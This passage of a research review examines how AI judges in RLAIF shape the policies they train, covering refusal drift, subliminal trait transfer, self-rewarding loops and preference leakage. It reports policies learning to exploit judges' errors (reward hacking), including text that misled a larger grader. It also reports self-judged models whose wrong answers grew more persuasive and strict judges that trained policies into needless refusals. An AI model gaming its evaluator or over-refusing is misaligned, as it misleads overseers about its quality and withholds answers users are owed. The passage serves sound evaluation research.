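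These refusals also moved the policy away from what its judge would have written. Yue and Vance had the Qwen judge answer one set of 1,500 questions itself. Where the strict judge had rejected a correct answer, it gave the correct answer itself 67 percent of the time for the Llama policy's questions and 81 percent for the Qwen policy's. The judge's verdicts were training the policies to say "I don't know" to questions that the judge could usually answer. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a judge's verdicts can pull a policy away from the judge's own behaviour.

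The loss was hard to see in the usual measures. Policies trained by strict judges refused to give about as many known answers as policies trained with random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 questions), but the two groups refused different kinds of questions. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges rejected many of the same answers.

The effect extended beyond capitals. On new questions asking which country a place is in, Llama refused 83 percent of those it had reliably answered correctly before training. It refused 42 percent when trained with equally strict random rejections, and 3 percent when trained with the answer key.

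It is less clear whether judges teach policies to avoid whole kinds of writing in the same way. Yue and Vance tried to test this by extending the experiment to open-ended requests, but could not because the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories.

### Taste in ideas

Gu and colleagues tested whether a policy can learn the preferences of one judge. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated the same 2,000 research ideas for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The team trained a reward model on each judge's ratings, then used that reward model's scores to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The reward also penalized poor quality, excessive length and bad formatting.

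None of the three judges had written any of the 2,000 ideas, and the policies never saw text written by their judges. The policies could therefore learn a judge's preferences only from its ratings.

Each judge then compared its own policy's ideas with those of the other two policies for 30 research requests. The judges preferred their own policies in all six comparisons, with 128 of the 180 votes. A difference in overall quality can't explain this, because Terra and Gemini ranked their two policies in opposite orders. Terra chose its own policy's idea 19 times out of 30, and Gemini chose its own policy's idea 29 times out of 30.

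The individual results are less certain than the total. Four of the six comparisons split 19 to 11 or close to it, which could easily happen by chance. The judges' preferences also overlapped a good deal. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as Gemini 91.3 percent of the time, almost as often as the one trained on Gemini's own ratings (91.9 percent).

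This is evidence that a judge can pass on preferences that other judges don't fully share. It reveals little about prose style, because a separate model removed promotional wording both before the reward model scored the ideas and before the judges compared the policies. In one variant, the reward model scored the ideas in their original wording. Terra preferred ideas from the standard version by 45 votes to 31, but Gu and colleagues did not examine how the writing differed between the two versions.

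### Traits hidden in the verdicts

A judge might also pass on a trait that has no visible connection to the text it scores. This idea comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated training data. In the original experiments, a model instructed to love owls or cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists became more likely to name the same animal as its favourite. Magistrali and colleagues, and Kim and Choi, asked whether this could happen if the policy wrote all the text and the judge supplied only scores or labels.

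Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's system prompt told it to love cats, lions or pandas, and the researchers gave each continuation this score:

log-probability with the animal prompt − log-probability with a neutral prompt

They labelled the highest-scoring continuation "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected", then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained another policy with the labels reversed. Both policies then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. If the labels had no effect, each policy should favour the judge's animal more strongly than the other policy does on about half of the questions.

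The signal was clear for cats and lions but absent for pandas. It was much less consistent when the judge had to state which of two lists it preferred, as judges normally do.

| How the labels were made | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Stated choice, judge with an animal prompt | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Stated choice, judge already trained to like the animal | 0% | 58% | 70% |
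| Stated choice, judge with both | 2% | 84% | 62% |

(Each figure is the share of questions on which the policy with normal labels favoured the animal more than the policy with reversed labels.)

For cats, the stated choices moved the policy in the wrong direction. The two methods' results may differ partly because the log-probability method paired the two extremes of five lists, while the stated-choice method compared only two lists. Even so, these results give little reason to expect that an ordinary judge's verdicts would reliably pass on a hidden trait.

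Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral prompt's log-probabilities, which left only the part of the judge's preference that the animal prompt added. Kim and Choi subtracted nothing. This made their test harder in one respect, because the policy had to pick up the trait from a much larger signal. In their experiment, the part that all the judges shared made up at least 96 percent of the judges' effect.

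In each experiment, the researchers trained two copies of the same policy under judges with different preferences. One judge might be told to love elephants and the other to love tigers. After 80 steps, the researchers measured how far the policies had moved apart in the probabilities they gave to the two animals' names. They varied the policy, the animals, the type of list and whether the judge got its preference from a prompt or from fine-tuning. This gave 48 combinations, of which they excluded two because the lists were unsuitable.

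In 17 combinations, the policy moved detectably toward its judge's animal, under a statistical test that should produce about one false positive among 17 such results. Six of the 17 involved only lists of numbers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, so that difference must have caused it.

The effects were small. Kim and Choi note that a transfer score of 0.035 means the relative odds of the two animal names differ by about 7 percent between the two policies. If those names were the only options and started out equally likely, one policy would choose elephants about 50.9 percent of the time and the other 49.1 percent. In several of the successful combinations, the animals the policies actually named hardly changed.

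The scores transmitted the trait through surface features of the lists. Judges told to love an animal favoured invented words that shared letters with its name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Most of these number preferences remained when the prompt told the judge to hate the animal. The scores seem to have depended more on the animal's name being in the prompt than on any attitude toward the animal.

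This makes it risky to describe the result as a policy adopting its judge's tastes. Some judges that Kim and Choi fine-tuned to prefer one animal over another kept that preference on new comparisons but did not pass it on to the models they trained. A judge's scores can reinforce something different from what the judge prefers when asked.

Whether the trait transferred also depended on how closely the judge and the policy were related. In the main experiments, the judge was built on the policy's own starting model. Judges from the other model family still changed the policy, and their scores reflected the animal, but they favoured different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges. If this held for style, a judge's quirks would pass most easily to a policy built on the same model.

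Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a reason to doubt that this limit is general. They used a model to score pairs from Tulu 2.5, an existing preference dataset, by how well each pair agreed with a prompt describing a trait, and kept the pairs that agreed most. Training on these pairs made models more sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one that selected the pairs. The pairs contained ordinary text on many subjects, which can express a trait in many more ways than a list of numbers can.

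Hu and colleagues also found that changing the training procedure could produce subliminal learning in models that had previously shown none. Kim and Choi may therefore have detected no effect under unrelated judges partly because of how they trained the policies.

Kim and Choi applied the same method to judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that some of these preferences carried over to the answers of the models they trained. Rudeness is much closer to style than a liking for elephants. But these judges also gave their rewards as log-probabilities rather than stated scores.

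### High scores without good writing

A policy can also earn high scores from its judge with text that resembles neither good writing nor the judge's usual answers. Liu and colleagues tested this using a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, used those models as judges to train policies, then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

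Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. When policies were trained with the judges that did not reason, their rewards kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them began to fall. The policies were learning to exploit errors that the small judges made but the larger gpt-oss-120b did not.

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but many of their answers were poor. The policies had learned to write a kind of text that misled the large model as well. This text also scored well on a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to discourage answers written to win high scores unfairly.

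The experiments did not measure how similar these answers were to the judges' own, but there is no sign that the judges would have answered the same prompts in a similar way. A rising score from a judge is therefore poor evidence that the policy has come to write more like the judge.

The experiment also shows the limits of testing a judge on a fixed set of texts. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree on such a set, yet the policies trained with them were very different. Most estimates of self-preference also come from fixed sets, which can show which existing texts a judge favours, but a policy may find other texts the judge favours that are not in the set.

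Some developers limit this risk by keeping an early checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model trained with a judge that ranked 16 answers to each prompt. Its developers kept the checkpoint from step 20 to limit drift, even though another scored higher with the judge. Some abilities had already declined by step 20, and the declines were still visible later in training.

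## When a model is trained on its own verdicts

A developer can have a model score its own answers instead of using an outside judge. Training on those scores can strengthen habits the model already has. The size of this effect depends largely on whether the judge changes during training.

### Moving judges, frozen judges and votes

In one design, the judge changes with the policy. After each round, the newly trained model writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores, so any preference strengthened in one round shapes the verdicts in the next. If the reference model is also updated each round, the sharpening compounds. With λ/β at 1, the common answer that rose from 60 to 78 percent in one round would reach 94 percent after two and 99.6 percent after three.

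Other developers use a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge. If the reference model also stays fixed, the best policy is the same in every round, and the common answer in the example never rises above 78 percent. If the reference model is updated each round and only the judge stays frozen, the common answer still reaches 94 percent after three rounds. In both cases the policy picks up the judge's preferences, but those preferences do not grow stronger in the judge itself.

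In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) froze the judge to keep its feedback stable. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric, and the method gave more of the reward to the tokens that most affected the verdict. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, after training with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. With judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters, it scored between 43.7 and 45.9. A small model can apparently judge its own answers about as usefully as a larger model can when it checks separate criteria, though the team did not examine style.

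In a third approach, the model answers a question many times, and each response that gives the majority answer earns a reward, with no judgment of its quality. If the majority answer is "Paris", a curt reply that gives it earns the same reward as a chatty one, so style should change only if it affects how often the model reaches the majority answer.

Even a small effect of that kind could matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that a format shared by all answers is reinforced by the reward from every problem, while a feature specific to one problem is reinforced only by the reward from that problem. If a numbered layout makes the majority answer slightly more likely on a thousand problems, training pushes toward that layout a thousand times. Long training on majority votes can make a policy collapse, although models that started out confident did not collapse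 in these experiments.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that repeated voting drives a policy toward its initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. This improves the policy if the answer was right and entrenches the mistake if it was wrong.

### The original self-rewarding experiment

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early experiment with a judge that changes during training, and the best known. The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the judging examples, and the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as humans had.

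The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times. For each prompt, the team paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, discarding ties, and trained the model on the resulting 3,964 pairs with DPO. The new model repeated the process, producing 6,942 pairs for a second round of training.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
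|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.94% | 1,092 characters | 78.7% |
| After one self-judged round | 15.38% | 1,552 characters | 80.4% |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 characters | 81.7% |

(GPT-4 decided the wins. The last column shows how often the model, acting as judge, put two answers in the same order as people did.)

The model's writing improved and its judging improved slightly, but its answers also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may explain part of the higher win rate, and they left open whether the model was exploiting its own scoring. They also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. The win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning, so they concluded that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

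The longer answers may not reflect Llama's own preferences, because the researchers wrote some of the preference into the grading prompt. It awarded a point for answers that were comprehensive, well organised and "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". Llama was also not the only judge, since Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop training. Without a matching run under a different judge, nobody can tell how much of the change came from self-judging.

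### Why the training signal fades

A later replication with Llama 3.1 8B found much slower growth in length. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four self-judged rounds, over which the average answer grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters, mostly in the first two. The win rate rose from 6.0 to 19.7 percent, and correcting for length left the final figure almost unchanged, at 19.9 percent.

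The quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Both answers came from the current model, so the rejected ones improved along with the preferred ones. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety that often follows reinforcement learning.

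This convergence can weaken DPO, whose update for each pair is, up to a weighting factor:

direction that makes the preferred answer likelier − direction that makes the rejected answer likelier

If two thank-you notes both open with "I hope this finds you well", the two directions largely cancel for that phrase. Training therefore does little to further reinforce or remove a habit that has spread to every answer. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the difference between the directions is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. The constant can vary from pair to pair, so the proof alone does not establish that training must stall, and the model's win rate was still rising in the fourth round.

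The team restored the contrast by also sampling answers from the initial model. If the worst of these scored lower than the current model's worst answer, it became the rejected answer. A temporary model, trained one step ahead, supplied some of the preferred answers. After two rounds, the win rate reached 29.4 percent and answers averaged 2,063 characters.

### When habits grow across rounds

The remedy may have a cost. Comparing new answers with old ones keeps pushing a model away from its starting point, and Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that an arrangement of this kind made habits grow. ("Idempotent" here means that repeating the training changes nothing further.)

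The researchers gave models traits such as superstitious optimism ("lucky") or a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"), then trained each generation on text from the one before. No judge chose the text. The DPO experiments always treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, as if a judge favoured the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored the traits on a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first trait-bearing model.

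Plain fine-tuning on a model's own answers rarely amplified a trait. In one case, the lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples but faded almost completely when they used 26. When they repeated the cases of growth with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the first trait-bearing model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that retrained that model. Training on free-form documents amplified traits in 12 of 270 runs.

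With DPO, however, the lucky and bliss traits grew under a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely grew.

Restarting every cycle from the initial model removed most of this growth, even though the preferred text still came from the latest generation. After a restart, only the example texts carry over, so each new model has to learn the trait from them again. Without restarts, each cycle adds to changes already in the weights. DPO's penalty for drifting also resets each cycle, because it is measured from the model at the start of that cycle.

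If one cycle can multiply the odds of a mannerism by 2.7, five continued cycles could multiply them by nearly 150, while five restarted cycles would multiply them by only about 2.7. In the experiments, mannerisms grew somewhat across restarted cycles only when the training schedule was unusually aggressive and each cycle used many examples, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

Besides carrying the weights forward, amplifying a trait seems to require preferred text that shows more of the trait than the rejected text does. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth in the trait when they trained one model continuously on its own documents, without rejected examples. Rejected answers from two generations back provided enough contrast.

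Yuan and colleagues also carried the weights forward, but both answers in each of their pairs came from the same model. A habit can grow in that design only if the judge tends to pick the answer that shows more of it, which may be what happened with length. Roe and colleagues cite a consistent theoretical result by Ren and colleagues (2024), which shows that existing biases must grow in an idealised form of repeated training. Ren's team tested this prediction for length with DPO.

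As a trait grew, the writing often got worse. One fine-tuned model with the lucky trait eventually produced mostly emojis. Under DPO the text stayed more readable, but sentences became short and repetitive, as in "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The DPO outcome is more worrying for a developer because the model still seems to work while its style becomes extreme. The main DPO runs used a 4-billion-parameter model, at most 160 pairs per cycle and 12 test questions per trait, so the results may not carry over to large training runs.

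### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about moving judges. They prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, but they use the model's own log-probability as the reward in place of a stated verdict. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the chance of failure after T rounds by:

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

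Here n is the number of answer pairs per round, and κ₀ measures the initial model's uncertainty. It is the average, across prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is one tenth on every prompt, κ₀ is 10. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the initial uncertainty soon has little effect.

The proof makes three main assumptions. The model must be able to represent the best policy for its reward. Its most likely answer must have a probability of at least c on every prompt and in every round, and must lead the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least γ.

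The confidence assumption is hard to meet for prose and fits short answers much better. If each token of a 200-token letter has a probability of 0.9, the whole letter has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, 1/√c is nearly 38,000, and the bound would be of little use without something like a billion pairs per round.

"Failure" also has a special meaning here. The model fails on a prompt if it gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that answers every request for a limerick with the same limerick therefore succeeds, so the theorem guarantees a loss of variety that a developer of a writing assistant might want to avoid. The process corrects only a lack of confidence and can leave a bad answer as the most likely one, although Fu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against a flawed starting point.

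### Higher scores without more correct answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model's answers improve when its own ratings of them rise. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou told the model to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and checked the results against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training used.

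After two rounds, the model accepted 94 percent of its answers to new problems, up from 72 percent, while its accuracy went from 21 to 20 percent. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89 percent of the new wrong answers, up from 65 percent before, so the answers themselves had become more persuasive. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

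Judges other than Qwen also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 percent, and a Gemma judge's from 76 to 92 percent. The persuasive errors had no obvious style in common. The wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted became shorter on average, but when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation with longer answers. The other two runs showed no inflation, so self-judging does not always go wrong in this way.

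The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is:

share of answers that are wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers − share that are right × rate of rejecting right answers

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. At 21 percent accuracy, the largest possible gap is 79 points, and the model's gap reached 74. With its normal reasoning, the model started at 84 percent accuracy, so the largest possible gap was 16 points, and the actual gap was 9.

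When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before assessing the policy's cut this to about 1 percent. In a further training run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy was rewarded only when the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The method needs answers that a program can match. If a judge compared the policy's eulogy with its own draft, it might simply reward the policy for writing something similar.

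### A vote taken before training

Yue and Vance used no judge in one version of their experiment on when to say "I don't know". They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Because the vote took place once, before training, the policy could not change which answers were rewarded.

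On new questions, this vote scored 0.2 points below the real answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged over six combinations of model and question set. The uncertainty ranged from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. The policies also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they had known. The Qwen policy refused 9 percent and the Llama policy 11 percent, compared with 82 and 98 percent after training with the strict Qwen judge. The vote did not favor or penalize any kind of question, so it had no such bias to pass on.

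The vote failed where the policy was overconfident. For Qwen on one question set, 29 of 32 samples had to agree before an answer was right half the time. The threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the score fell 3.4 points below the score with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers. Better-informed judges also led to higher scores than the vote, by 2.0 points on average with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 3.1 with a judge that could see the correct answer.

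### Sharpening and variety

Self-judging does little harm when a question has one right answer and the model already gives it most of the time. A model that always names Quito as the capital of Ecuador has lost no useful variety. If the model's most common answer is wrong, training can entrench the error. If many answers would be good, as with a toast or a short story, training the model towards its most common answers discards useful alternatives, even when every remaining answer is fine.

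But a stronger habit doesn't always mean less variety. Roe and colleagues tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. Under continued DPO, it rose at first as the lucky trait grew, and fell sharply only in runs where the text stopped making sense. A model can thus mention good luck in nearly every reply while finding more ways to phrase it. A developer who measured only the unpredictability of the wording would miss the growing habit.

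The self-rewarding experiments provide little direct evidence about the variety of a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues reported how long the answers were but not how much answers to the same prompt differed. The closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that preferred and rejected answers, the ones the model had scored highest and lowest for the same prompt, grew more similar. This suggests that the model's range had narrowed, but the measure does not separate wording from substance.

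## Telling drift toward the judge from improvement and from imitation

A policy may score higher with its judge after training because it writes better answers, because it has learned habits that the judge favors, or because it has copied the judge's style from text in its training data. The score alone does not show which of these explanations apply.

An independent evaluator would help, but the model used to train a policy, or a closely related one, often evaluates it too, as GPT-4 did with Zephyr. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, three popular tests that GPT-4 grades. All three ranked models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, that had learned from text written by GPT models.

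### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is the inflated score a judge gives a model trained on text from that judge or a related model. Li and colleagues call the trained model the student and the model that wrote its training text the generator. They measure the inflation against the score from an unrelated judge of similar ability. The generator and judge are related if they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, or if one is a further-trained version of the other or learned from its text.

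In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used base models because models already trained as assistants might have learned from another model's text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then served as judges, comparing the fine-tuned models' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

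On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a 55.1 percent win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave that student 36.8 percent. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 percent higher than the midpoint of the two, 45.95 percent. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9 percent, and the leakage score is the average of the two results, 18.4 percent. When two students are closely matched, the score is nearly the same as the gap between the win rates the two judges give one student, which was 18.3 points here.

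The inflation was largest when the generator and judge were the same model:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

(Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as judges, averaged over the two tests.)

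Judges showed almost as much bias towards models trained on their text indirectly. In the two tests of this, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training text for a second student, and the original model still favoured the second student. A developer who takes training text from a small open model may therefore get inflated scores from a GPT judge without having used GPT text directly.

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it misses any preference they share. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero (−0.1 percent with Mistral students and 1.7 percent with Qwen students), and all the high scores in the main experiment came from pairs that included Gemini. Human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least. Much of the measured leakage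 may therefore come from Gemini having an unusual style or taste.

The students' answers carried traces of their generators. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so recognition is unlikely to explain the inflation.

Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features while keeping the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent when the rewriting removed style, 9.8 percent when it removed formatting and 11.2 percent when it removed wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8 percent to between 14 and 15 percent when the rewriting removed style or formatting, but hardly changed when it removed wording. Surface features seem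 to account for a good part of the leakage, although rewriting may also have made all the answers more alike by adding the rewriting model's own habits.

### Copying text and learning from verdicts

In these experiments, the students learned by reproducing a generator's text. RLAIF, however, may never train a policy on its judge's text. To test that case, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers that GPT-4o or Gemini had compared. The leakage score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent when the student learned by copying.

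The 5.2 percent figure is evidence that a judge favours a policy trained on its verdicts, but it does not show that the policy writes like the judge, since a policy can score well with its judge without resembling it. The figure also comes from one small model and one pair of judges, and it varied between tests, from 7.7 percent on Arena-Hard to 2.7 percent on AlpacaEval.

In early work on RLAIF, much of the gain from AI feedback came from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. Around 2023, developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on verdicts from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that the second step could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no verdicts, worked as well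 or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the verdicts, the verdicts added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in GPT-4's place.

In each comparison, the judge that supplied the verdicts also graded the finished models, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues thought this favoured RLAIF. The leakage results suggest it may have favoured fine-tuning even more, because copying a judge's text inflates that judge's scores more than learning from its verdicts does. The RLAIF models had also done some copying, because each preference pair contained one answer from the model that wrote the fine-tuning data. When that model was GPT-4, a verdict for its answer trained the policy toward GPT-4's text.

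More recent experiments show that a policy can improve under a judge no larger than itself, as the Qwen model that graded its own medical answers did. In *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter policy improved as much under a judge of its own size as under one with 235 billion parameters. However, the larger model had written the rubrics by comparing answers from stronger models with the policy's own. Some of the advantage of a stronger judge can apparently come from the rubric.

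### Training again with a different judge

If a policy's gains depend on one judge's taste, training with another judge should produce different results. Zhang and colleagues trained three copies of the same Qwen2.5 policy on the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated all three.

| Training judge | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
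| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Sonnet did not give the policy it trained the highest score on any of the tests. This counts against a large bias from training on a judge's verdicts, at least when the judge checks specific criteria one at a time. Sonnet could still have favored its own policy, however. It rewarded longer answers during training, and more of that policy's answers then hit the length limit, so any marks lost that way could have hidden the bias.

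Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, ran a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images, video and text. The model reasons in a compressed notation of short phrases and arrows. During training, a judge compared its steps with a reference solution by GPT-5.1, and fixed rules penalised long-winded steps. The team repeated the whole training run with seven judges:

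| Training judge | Accuracy | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 449 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 378 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.5% | 244 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.7% | 284 tokens |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.2% | 207 tokens |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.9% | 213 tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 260 tokens |

Except with the smallest judge, the policies' accuracy varied by little more than a point, while the longest outputs were over 80 percent longer than the shortest. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the choice of judge hardly mattered. The differences in length don't follow the judges' model families, since policies with Qwen judges produced both the shortest and the longest outputs.

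When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to answer the same tests in the compressed notation, it used an average of 130 tokens. The policy used 163 tokens before reinforcement learning and 260 after training with GPT-5.5 as judge, so it moved away from the judge's own length. The comparison is rough because the two models may split text into tokens differently, and because the reward included extra credit for useful steps, which probably lengthened the outputs under every judge. Even so, this is another case where training on a judge's verdicts did not make a policy write more like the judge.

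### Scoring the same policy with another judge

Scoring the results with a second judge takes much less compute than training again. It works best when both judges read the same text. Xu and colleagues saved 16 answers to each of 1,000 training questions at the start, middle and end of a run with Qwen3-235B as judge, then had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score them too.

The average reward Qwen gave rose from 0.602 to 0.920 over the run. GPT-5.5's rose from 0.600 to 0.867 and Gemini's from 0.618 to 0.891, so about 85 percent of the gain also appeared in the scores of judges from other families. The remaining 15 percent may reflect habits that only Qwen rewarded, or the other two judges may be stricter about good answers than about poor ones. The 85 percent probably overstates how far the judges agree, because part of the reward came from fixed rules that gave the same points whichever judge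 was scoring.

*Autorubric* describes a less controlled check. Training a small Qwen policy with Gemini 3 Flash as judge raised its average score on 81 prompts by 0.039, with the largest gains in style, phrasing and format. When GPT-5.4-mini did the scoring, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. But the researchers generated new answers for the second judge, so they could not tell whether the judge or the answers caused the drop. They had also used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints, so some of the original gain was probably luck, and new answers would tend to score lower under any judge.

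Switching between two versions of one evaluator can change the apparent gain. On the legal test in *QUBRIC*, training raised the score by 8.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator and by 4.2 with Sonnet 4.6. The untrained model's score also dropped from 54.0 to 37.1 with the newer version, so a comparison is valid only if the new evaluator scores the untrained model too.

Some researchers plan for this from the start. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen policy to talk with people who have dementia, using a larger Qwen model as judge. They chose Claude Opus 4.7 for the final evaluation to avoid a bias toward Qwen's style, and checked its scores against DeepSeek-V3.2. Six caregivers and four other experts also compared the conversations and preferred the new policy to the alternatives. The human comparison matters because judges from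 different families can share a weakness, as they did with the persuasive wrong answers in Zhou's experiment.

### An experiment that would isolate the pull

Changing the judge or the evaluator shows whether a gain in score or accuracy depends on one model. But almost none of these studies compared the policy's writing with the judge's, so they do not show whether the policy's writing moved toward the judge's. Gu and colleagues' experiment with three judges came close to making this comparison, but it left out most differences in style.

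A direct test would train copies of one policy, each with a different judge but the same prompts, rubric and penalty. To rule out imitation, the original policy should have learned from human-written answers and none of the judges' text. Throughout training, the researchers would compare each policy's answers to new prompts with every judge's answers to the same prompts.

With two judges, A and B, let s(A, B) be the similarity between the policy that A trained and B's own writing. The pull specific to a policy's own judge is then:

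½ × [s(A, A) − s(B, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B)]

Suppose both policies start with a similarity of 40 out of 100 to each judge. After training, each scores 60 for its own judge and 50 for the other, so the formula gives a pull of 10 points. Each policy has also moved 10 points toward the other judge. The formula excludes this shared movement, which could come from better writing or from a general chatbot style. If the policies had instead reached 55 for both judges, the pull would be zero, even though each policy had become more like its own judge.

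Having people rate the answers without knowing which policy wrote them would help explain the shared movement. If the answers became more like both judges' writing but no better, the policies probably learned a common style. Raters could also pick out pairs of equally good answers, and researchers could check whether the pull remained in those pairs. Without this check, a policy could seem to imitate its judge just because the judge writes well and trained it to write better. Training another copy of the policy on human verdicts would show how much of the shared movement occurs without an AI judge.

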